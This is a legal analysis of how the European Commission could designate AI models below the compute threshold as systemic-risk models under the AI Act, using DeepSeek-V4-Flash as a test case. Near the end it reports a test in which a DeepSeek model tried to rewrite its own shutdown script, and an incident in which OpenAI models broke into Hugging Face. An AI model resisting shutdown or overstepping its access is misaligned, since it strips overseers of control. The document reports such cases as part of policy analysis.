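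Article 52(4) is the safer basis for designating a model below the compute threshold. The Commission does not have to prove that the provider broke the law by failing to notify it, and the "equivalent" standard arguably allows a small shortfall, unlike the "match or exceed" standard that applies under Article 52(1). The main advantage of Article 52(1) is that the provider's duties start earlier. The Commission can rely on Article 52(4) and add Article 52(1) as an alternative when the evidence supports both.

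### Who has to notify

The provider of any model that has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), must notify the Commission. It must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information that demonstrates that the condition is met. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the two weeks start on the next working day, so for a model that qualifies on a Friday they start on Monday.

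A developer that has reserved enough chips for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the run begins that the total will pass the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission months before there is a finished model to test.

A developer that uses less compute cannot know that its model matches the leading models until it has evaluated it, and the deadline for notifying the Commission may pass before then. Read literally, Article 52(1) starts the two-week notification period when the model meets the condition, not when tests show that it does. If training ends on 1 March and the tests finish on 22 March, the deadline passes in mid-March, before the developer has the results. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine for missing this deadline, but the developer should notify the Commission as soon as it has the results.

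The Commission has described the duty to notify in different ways. Its summary of Article 52 tells providers to notify once a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the Commission's help site, refers to providers who know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Neither description limits the duty to compute, whereas the GPAI Guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for now. None of these documents is binding. A cautious provider below the threshold would notify anyway, but one that wanted to avoid the additional duties could point to the Guidelines.

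The Commission has five years to fine a provider that wrongly fails to notify it. The period starts on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it stops. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### How a model comes to the Commission's attention

If a company has visibly trained a model above the threshold without notifying the Commission, the missing notification is a warning sign. Most providers of models below the threshold correctly send no notification, so the AI Office cannot use the lack of one to tell strong models from weak ones and has to find the strong ones itself.

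Recital 113 refers to the AI Office's own monitoring for this purpose. So far much of its contact with companies has taken place in technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". These dialogues continued after the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and mostly concern providers that the AI Office already regards as developers of the most advanced models. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

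Tips may help more with an obscure model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. An employee might reveal that a model matched the leading ones in internal tests. A customer might notice that a cheap model does work that previously required a leading one. However, both channels are for reporting infringements, and building a very good model is not one. The informant would have to suspect that the provider should have notified the Commission, or use the channel slightly outside its stated purpose.

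Civil society groups want the EU to be able to independently verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Verifying these claims would require more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole AI Office employed in June 2026.

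### Requests for information

Once the Commission suspects that a model qualifies for designation, it can use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require from the provider, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for the answer.

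The technical documentation must also include the provider's evaluation results, so a single request could give the Commission evidence on most of the Annex XIII criteria. For an open-source model exempt from the documentation duty, the Commission would have to request the same facts as additional information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a simple request but must not answer it misleadingly. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and Article 91 obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. In practice the Commission seems to proceed in stages. Euractiv's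 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and that a company that ignores the new one risks a fine.

The requests went to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported, and MLex located them in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

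- how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The requests about copyright went to a wider group, including developers that had not published a summary of their training data. Virkkunen added that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

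None of these reported questions concerns whether an unclassified model belongs in the systemic-risk category. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office had sorted the recipients before it wrote to them. If a developer had wrongly left its model out of the category and the AI Office had agreed, the developer would have received the shorter list. But Mätzler takes the requests to mean that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk by now. The AI Office could ask for a record of that check. A developer below the threshold would then have to disclose the results of any comparison it had made with the leading models.

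Article 91(3) also lets the Commission request information for the scientific panel without having to assess compliance, but the panel must first have a rapporteur and 20 supporting members.

### Testing the model directly

Documents show what a provider has measured, but the provider may have tested the model poorly or left out the most relevant tests. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. The Commission can request access to the model through an application programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

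Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how far that access can go. The European Commission must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- the model's weights, which are its trained parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it;
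- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

These details matter for a contested designation because tests through a public interface can miss some of what a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may still be able to answer them, and testers who have the weights can train the refusals away and measure the underlying ability. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without them, a provider could grant access but allow so few queries an hour that a large benchmark would take months. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, so that the provider cannot use undisclosed test questions to train the next version of the model to do better or worse on them.

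The Commission can use its open call for outside experts to create a standing list of experts for later evaluations. It can also hire experts under the EU's procurement rules. Before appointing an expert, it must examine their security arrangements, since a stolen copy of a leading model's weights could be very valuable.

### The circularity in Article 92

The AI Office can use these powers on only two grounds. Point (a) of Article 92(1) allows it to assess whether a provider complies with its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Point (b) allows it to investigate systemic risks "of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

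Point (b) covers only models already in the systemic-risk category, although it looks like the natural basis for an evaluation before designation. To use it, the Commission would already have to know that the model belongs in the category, which is what the evaluation is meant to establish. This causes little difficulty for models above 10^25 FLOP, because they are presumed to be in the category without any test, but it is a problem for models below the threshold, where tests matter most.

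A model with high-impact capabilities arguably enters the systemic-risk category automatically under Article 51(1)(a), before anyone tests it or adopts a decision. If the AI Office has good reason to think that a model has such capabilities, it could argue that Article 92(1)(b) already applies. That provision mentions qualified alerts about a concrete risk, which gives the argument some support because Article 90 does not restrict those alerts to classified models. An alert about an unclassified model would be much less useful if the AI Office could not follow it with an evaluation. The provider could reply that a suspicion does not make its model one "with systemic risk", and that the legislators could easily have written "models that may present" such risk.

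Point (a) is the better basis. Notifying the Commission is an obligation under the Act, so the AI Office can evaluate a model to find out whether its provider should have notified. It would first have to request information under Article 91 and explain why the answer was insufficient, for example because the provider had run no agent tests or had refused to share the results. If the evaluation showed that the model was as capable as the most advanced models, it would establish both that the provider had a duty to notify and that the Commission could designate the model.

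The Commission has itself weakened this argument by treating compute as the only trigger for notification. A provider that clearly used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore object that testing the model's abilities is unnecessary, since on the Commission's own reading no result could show a breach. The AI Office might have other compliance questions that would justify narrower tests, such as whether the evaluation results in the provider's documentation are accurate or whether the provider counted its compute correctly. A full assessment of whether the model is as capable as the most advanced models would be easier to justify if the Commission first revised the Guidelines or adopted capability benchmarks by delegated act.

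The gap is smaller in practice because officials, like the panel's experts, can test a publicly available model without any special power. A provider can also agree to an evaluation. The circularity is a serious obstacle mainly when a provider restricts access to its model and the model's training compute, honestly calculated, is well below the threshold.

To show that a candidate is equivalent to the most advanced models, the Commission needs results for those models as well as for the candidate. The most advanced models are already classified as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can request their providers' evaluations under Article 91 and, if necessary, test the models under Article 92(1)(b).

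### The hearing and the decision

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives providers detailed rights, but only in evaluations and in proceedings that may end in a fine (Article 1). A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in a reply of up to 50 pages, and can see the Commission's file. No equivalent regulation covers designation, although being designated can cost a small developer more than a modest fine would.

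General EU law fills much of the gap. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and the right to see their file. It also requires the institution to give reasons for its decisions. The Commission would therefore have to send the provider its provisional case, including the benchmark results it relied on, and consider the reply before deciding.

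The AI Act probably sets a minimum period for that reply. A clause in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company what remedies it has, and give it at least 10 working days to comment beforehand unless the matter is too urgent. The clause refers to providers in general and is not expressly limited to supervision, though the Commission could argue that it does not cover designation because Article 94 is in the chapter on supervision rather than Chapter V. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a legal commentary on the investigative powers, also says the right to be heard applies before any measure, decision or order, except in an emergency.

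Confidential data about competitors could be a bigger problem than the length of the hearing. If the Commission compares a start-up's model with unpublished results from OpenAI or Google, the start-up needs to check those results to defend itself, but the larger companies will call them trade secrets. In cases that can lead to fines, the Commission can show such documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts who are barred from sharing them with their client. It could do the same for a designation, or avoid the problem by relying only on public benchmarks and its own tests.

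The Commission has to connect the evidence to the legal test in its reasons for a designation. At a minimum, it would need to identify the most advanced models it used for comparison and the date of the comparison, explain how it weighed the seven criteria, and answer the provider's main objections. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but Article 52 does not require it to do so before a designation.

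The provider can ask the General Court to annul the designation decision, normally within two months of being notified. The additional duties still apply during the case unless the court suspends them.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list covers all such models, including those classified because of their compute.

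If the Commission reassesses a model under Article 52(5) and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months after that decision before asking again. For a model designated on 15 January 2027, the provider could first request reassessment on 15 July. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 October, the next request could follow on 1 April 2028. Article 52(5) sets no deadline for the Commission's response. It also sets no new waiting period if the Commission declines to reassess, so a provider with fresh evidence could apparently apply again at once.

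### Precedents from the Digital Markets Act

The Commission has experience with a similar power under the Digital Markets Act. After a market investigation, it can designate a company as a gatekeeper even if the company's service does not meet the law's thresholds. That law lists seven elements to assess, including the number of users and how hard it is for them to switch to a competitor. The Commission has to consider only the relevant ones, whereas the AI Act requires it to consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII.

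The Commission first used this power on iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets. It opened the investigation on 5 September 2023, the day it designated the iPhone's operating system, and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024. iPadOS had fewer end-users than the threshold of 45 million a month, but the number was close and the Commission expected it to rise. The number of business users was 11 times the threshold of 10,000. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in. End-users who owned other Apple products had reasons to stay with an Apple tablet, and app developers, particularly of games, needed access to iPadOS's many valuable customers. Apple had six months to comply.

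The iPadOS case shows the Commission is willing to designate a service that misses a numerical threshold when the other evidence is strong. The closest parallel under the AI Act would be a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP that matched the leading models on good evaluations. The case is weaker support for designating a model trained with a tenth of that compute, because iPadOS missed its threshold only narrowly. It also does not clarify the meaning of "equivalent", because gatekeeper status depends on a company's market position, not on how advanced its product is.

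On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations of two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Neither met the thresholds for size, user numbers and market position, but the Commission's preliminary view was that both held very strong positions in relation to businesses and consumers. It wanted to establish whether they were important gateways between the two groups despite not meeting the thresholds. It aimed to finish within about 12 months, the standard target for such investigations.

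If the Commission took as long to investigate an AI model as it took with iPadOS, the main ground for designation could disappear before it finished, because a model that matches the leaders at release falls behind them within months. Waiting strengthened the iPadOS case because the Commission expected the number of users to grow.

An AI case could be quicker, because the Commission has to test a model rather than analyse a market. The durations below are invented but plausible for a provider that answers on time.

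| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Provider answers the information request | 4 |
| AI Office examines the answer | 2 |
| AI Office consults the Board and requests access | 3 |
| Provider arranges access | 2 |
| Experts test the model | 6 |
| Officials draft the provisional case | 4 |
| Provider comments | 2 |
| Commission considers the reply and decides | 3 |
| Total | 26 |

Even if the AI Office started on the day of release and reached a decision in 26 weeks, a model that kept up with the leaders for seven months would fall behind about a month later. If officials could test the model through ordinary public access, they could skip the first four steps and finish in 15 weeks. The time needed for the remaining steps would depend mostly on how quickly the Commission worked, because the provider's 10 working days are a small part of the total.

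The Digital Markets Act also has two useful rules that the AI Act lacks. It requires the Commission to try to finish an investigation within a set period, and it lets the Commission designate a company on the facts available if the company seriously and persistently obstructs the investigation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that withholds information or access, but the Commission must still prove that the model meets the test.

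The European Commission also has little power to keep a model off the market while it investigates. Under Article 5 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it can order urgent interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, but only if the provider appears to have infringed the Act. Before designation, the provider of a model below the threshold has no duty under Article 55 to test the model or reduce its risks, so it can hardly have infringed that article. The Commission would need to find another apparent infringement, such as a missing copyright policy, even if its actual concern was that the model could help someone attack a hospital's network.

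### The record so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any AI model under either power by early December 2026, or to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires. Its notice on the start of enforcement describes the duties of providers of the most advanced models, the scientific panel and the new reporting tools, but mentions neither a designation nor a list. Its answer about the enforcement powers, which covers information requests, evaluations, fines and the withdrawal of models, also mentions neither. Neither text rules out a designation, but an unannounced one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to publish, since the name of a model already on the market is rarely a trade secret.

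The lack of designations is unsurprising. For the first year, the Commission could not make providers supply evidence. Since August 2026, the AI Office has focused on well-known companies and on the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is harder to explain why the Commission has not published the list required by Article 52(6), although the article sets no date for the first version. The AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025, so it presumably knows of enough models to publish at least a partial list. Without it, a customer or scientist who finds a capable model with low training compute cannot check whether its provider has already notified the Commission. A provider that wants to compare its own model with the most advanced ones also cannot look up which models are officially in the category.

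## A test case: a capable open-weight model trained with less compute

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an open-weight language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026. It makes a good test of the designation route because DeepSeek published enough about its training to show that it is well below the compute threshold. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, trained on 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

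6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a quarter of the threshold.

The larger model in the same series, V4-Pro, is a less suitable test case. It has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before any post-training, 3% below the threshold. Even modest post-training would put it above the threshold, where the compute presumption applies.

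Stronger open-weight models probably exceed the threshold too. The Chinese company Moonshot released *Kimi K3* in July, and its model card lists 104 billion active parameters. Training a model with that many active parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Flash.

### How much post-training could add

DeepSeek does not disclose how much compute it used for post-training. It trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then combined their abilities into a final model through a form of distillation. The final model generates an answer, a specialist calculates the probability of each possible next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the final model's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

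Under the GPAI Guidelines, training the final model counts towards the total. The compute used to write and assess the answers probably counts too, because it produces non-public training data. Training the specialists probably does not count, because they are teacher models.

Even on generous assumptions about post-training, V4-Flash stays below the threshold. Generating each post-training token takes about 26 billion FLOP, and training the final model on it takes 78 billion. If one specialist model as large as V4-Pro assesses each token, that adds 98 billion, for a total of 202 billion. To use up the 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP remaining below the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to post-train V4-Flash on about 37 trillion tokens, more than it used in pretraining. If post-training instead took 20% of all training compute, as Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be about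 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What an outsider can establish

V4-Flash is clearly a general-purpose model. It generates language, and its compute is 25 times the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4 in its documentation as "a general-purpose AI model". The table applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII to V4-Flash using public information.

| Criterion | Public evidence on V4-Flash | Effect on the case |
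|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 284 billion, 13 billion active; V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion | Slightly against |
| (b) Data | 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | Slightly for |
| (c) Compute | About 2.5 to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP; no figures for cost, time or energy | Against |
| (d) Modalities | Text only; a separate experimental version accepts images | Neutral |
| (e) Capabilities | Comparable with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning; weaker on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks | Mixed |
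| (f) Business users | No figure | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | No figure | Unknown |

The information on the experimental image version comes from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and most of the rest comes from DeepSeek's documents. Those documents contain no user numbers. DeepSeek could not supply a complete count of users because it releases the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them.

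Other evidence suggests that the model could be widely used. 虎嗅's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the European market, says that the software company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% by switching from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. It also cites press reports that more European companies are using Chinese models for some tasks. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. None of this shows that V4-Flash has 10,000 business users in the Union, so the Commission would need figures from cloud hosts to rely on the presumption in point (f).

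### The case at release

The decision would depend on criterion (e). At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Flash performed about as well on difficult reasoning problems as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which OpenAI and Google had released in late 2025. If the leading group includes models up to about seven months behind the best, V4-Flash belonged in it for reasoning. The Commission could add that the model can use tools and work with up to a million tokens at once, and that anyone can run it without the safeguards of a hosted service.

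However, V4-Flash knows much less than the larger V4-Pro. Before post-training, it correctly answered 30% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, compared with 55% for V4-Pro. It also trailed V4-Pro on the most complex agent tasks. V4-Pro itself was slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning, and DeepSeek estimated from this gap that it trailed the most advanced models by three to six months.

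A designation based on these results alone would be easy to contest. V4-Flash nearly matches slightly older leading models in one area but clearly trails in others, and the gap on agent tasks matters because the Commission thinks autonomy could be decisive. The Commission would have a much stronger case if its own tests showed that V4-Flash was about as helpful as the leading models for a particular dangerous activity, such as attacking computer networks. The model's reasoning ability makes such a result plausible enough to justify testing, despite its low training compute.

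### The case six months later

By 24 October 2026, GPT-5.2 was ten months old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released much stronger models. Even for reasoning, V4-Flash no longer belonged to a leading group that included models up to seven months behind the frontier. The gap in agent tasks had presumably grown too, since much recent progress had been in longer, more autonomous tasks.

The evidence of wide use would probably have been stronger by then, because companies had time to build products on the model. But wide use cannot easily make up for weaker capabilities, since a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission should not have designated V4-Flash in October unless the model still increased a particular danger as much as the newest models did.

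Open-weight models would look stronger if judged by user preferences. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports the ranking for 16 to 22 November from Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, while a version of Gemini 4 led with 1,527. Under the standard Elo formula, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer Kimi K3's answer about 44% of the time. But many everyday questions do not require a leading model's full ability, so these votes are poor evidence that the two models are equally capable on dangerous tasks.

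If V4-Pro's compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, it would continue to be presumed to pose systemic risk unless DeepSeek persuaded the Commission otherwise, even though V4-Pro has also fallen behind the leading models. The less capable model, which came out on the same day and is close to V4-Pro on reasoning, would enter the category only if the Commission designated it.

### A calendar from release to decision

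The calendar below assumes that the weights are public, so the Commission can test the model without the provider's help, and that the Commission can use all the powers now in force. Each number is the week in which a step finishes, counted from the model's release.

| Step | Own initiative | After an alert | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office or panel members notice the model | 3 | 3 | None (estimate) |
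| Panel prepares and adopts an alert | – | 7 | None (estimate) |
| AI Office decides how to follow up the alert | – | 9 | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Experts test the model | 9 | 15 | None (estimate) |
| Commission sends its provisional case | 13 | 19 | None (estimate) |
| Provider comments | 15 | 21 | Probably at least 10 working days |
| Commission decides and informs the provider | 18 | 24 | None (estimate) |
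| Provider can first request reassessment | 44 | 50 | Six months after designation |

The additional duties would begin in week 18 or 24. An 18-week procedure that began when V4-Flash was released would have ended on 28 August 2026. By then GPT-5.2 was more than eight months old, so the main ground for designation had probably disappeared about two months earlier.

The Commission would be unlikely to overlook a capable open-weight model for long, because the release is public and anyone can download and test the model within hours. An obscure developer's model might escape attention for a few weeks, but a new DeepSeek model would not. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Unlike an open-weight release, that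 incident took place during a company's internal testing.

The greater risk is that better models overtake the candidate while the Commission is preparing its decision. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates to measure how long before each open-weight release a proprietary model had first reached the same score. The next table shows how long each model would have remained in the leading group, again assuming that the group reaches back seven months, or 213 days.

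| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Days left in the leading group | Decision possible in 18 weeks (126 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 149 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 142 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 118 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 83 | No |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 38 | No |

An alert from the panel would extend the procedure to 24 weeks (168 days), and all five models would have dropped out by then. Some of these models exceed the compute threshold and need no designation, but they show how little time the Commission would have to designate a comparable model below it.

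The Commission can save time by keeping current results for the leading models, hiring evaluators and drafting a standard decision before a release. If this reduced testing from six weeks to three and drafting from four to two, a decision on the Commission's own initiative would take 13 weeks, or 91 days. That would be quick enough for Kimi K3 but eight days too slow for DeepSeek-R1. The Commission would gain more time, about 60 days, if it accepted models up to nine months behind as equivalent, but the decision would be harder to defend in court.

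### A provider outside the Union

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the Union normally have to appoint a representative within it, but Article 54 exempts open-source providers unless their model presents a systemic risk. Before designating a model, the Commission may therefore have no local contact for a company like DeepSeek.

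For an open-weight model this is mostly an inconvenience, because the Commission can test the model and estimate its compute without the provider. Cooperation matters more after designation, when the provider has to assess risks and report incidents. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can then fine an uncooperative provider or restrict the model's access to the market. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the Union. Restricting DeepSeek's own online service would be easier, but would not affect copies that European companies run themselves.

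DeepSeek may have reasons to cooperate. On 3 December 2026 it published a systemic risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. These risks closely match the main ones in the EU's code of practice. The policy also sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers. It does not commit DeepSeek to share anything with the AI Office, but the company would already have some of the procedures Article 55 requires.

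A provider might instead stop offering new models in Europe. Under the GPAI Guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the Union market, a company that builds the model into a product there counts as the model's provider. A small European software company could take on duties that DeepSeek had avoided. DeepSeek cannot easily exclude the Union market for V4-Flash, because the MIT licence it has already granted contains no such exclusion.

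### Weights that anyone can copy

Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the Commission can retrieve every copy, so designation would come too late for some dangers. Someone who wanted V4-Flash for an attack could have saved a copy in April 2026 and kept using it, whatever the developer or the Commission did later.

Safeguards on a hosted service do not protect against this either. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Evaluators should therefore test an open-weight model without guardrails, since users can run it that way.

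Designation would still affect DeepSeek's later releases. The GPAI Guidelines treat later versions developed from the same large pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle, so DeepSeek would have to assess the risks of an updated V4-Flash before releasing it. Cloud hosts could use the results to decide whether to offer the model and with what protections. DeepSeek's new policy already requires separate approval for open weights, so the company could offer a future model online and keep its weights private.

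The duties would mostly stay with DeepSeek even if others changed the model. As a rough guide, the Commission regards a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for V4-Flash. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute, so someone who published a dangerous version made this way would usually have no duties as a model provider under the Act.

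For these reasons, designation is a weak remedy once a model's weights are public, and the Commission would gain more from acting before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. That exclusion would hardly help DeepSeek with its April release, which it called a "preview", because anyone could download and use the weights.

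### Training to just under the threshold

V4-Pro's compute is close to the threshold, though nothing in DeepSeek's technical report suggests that the company chose the model's size for legal reasons. A developer that wanted to avoid the presumption could do so with a modest loss of capability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, halving compute from 2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP lowers a model's capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points, which the leading models gain in about two and a half months.

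A developer just above the threshold could also use the permitted 30% error to report a figure below it, or move more of its training into teacher models.

Designation is a reasonable answer to these tactics because it doesn't require the Commission to prove that a provider intended to avoid the rules. A model that has lost only two or three months of progress may still match the leading group. The AI Office could routinely test every prominent model with reported or estimated compute between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This would include some models whose developers weren't trying to avoid the rules, but testing would do them little harm, and developers would gain less by staying just below the threshold.

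### The burden on a small developer

DeepSeek can probably afford the additional duties. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a better example of the opposite concern, an open-weight model by the American company Arcee AI and two partners. The model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. At $2 an hour for the hypothetical chip from the earlier cost estimate, pretraining would cost about $1.9 million.

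For a developer of that size, complying could cost a lot relative to training. Under the code of practice, it would have to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer would also lose its open-source exemption from documentation requirements. It would have to keep the required documents for at least 10 years after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The maximum fine for such a company would be €15 million.

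The Act allows some flexibility. Recital 109 calls for duties proportionate to the type of provider, and for exempting people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes from compliance duties. In a company of 20 people, one person could reasonably hold several of the four responsibilities, although someone else should check that person's work independently. But Article 55 contains no exception for small companies, and a dangerous capability is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that developed it.

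The legal test protects small developers better than an exemption would. The Commission can designate a small developer's model only if it is equivalent to the most advanced ones, and few models trained for $2 million will be. When one is, the Commission or a national authority could help with the cost by providing evaluators and computing power. Without that help, the developer might stop publishing its weights, and outside researchers would be unable to study the model.

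### What officials, researchers and developers have said

Public debate has focused more on the compute threshold than on whether the Commission should designate a particular open-weight language model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier linked the two when he told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown "that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time, that the Commission should add benchmarks and capability indicators, and that the AI Office could designate models based on capabilities.

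The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the threshold on similar grounds. It argued that counting FLOP departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another, and could soon become a poor measure of risk. It added that open-weight models, and models built on other models' outputs, don't fit well into the simple chain from model to system to user that the Act assumes. These criticisms support using designation, but they also suggest that naming one provider may not reach everyone who shapes a widely copied model.

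Replacing compute as a criterion is difficult, however. *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the search for other criteria had begun by February 2025, but that officials would struggle to keep up with the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resources of its enforcement. Both problems make a quick decision on an open-weight model less likely.

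Some critics of open-weight developers want stricter enforcement of the ordinary rules first. EuroProspects found that 97% of the Chinese open-source models it reviewed had permissive licences and 88% were accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclosed basic information about their training data. It also accused American and European companies of presenting open-weight models as open source. The Commission could enforce every provider's duty to publish a training summary without designating any model, and the summaries could give it better evidence on criterion (b).

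Advice to developers is not always reliable. The commentary in 虎嗅 says that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties, whether or not they are open source, but the Act contains no such rule. V4-Flash has four times that many parameters, and the duties would still apply to it only if it matched the leading models or the Commission designated it. An online guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, describes the law correctly and mentions the designation route. However, it broadly equates systemic-risk models with "frontier models" and does not cover their additional duties, so a developer whose model the Commission designated would need other guidance.
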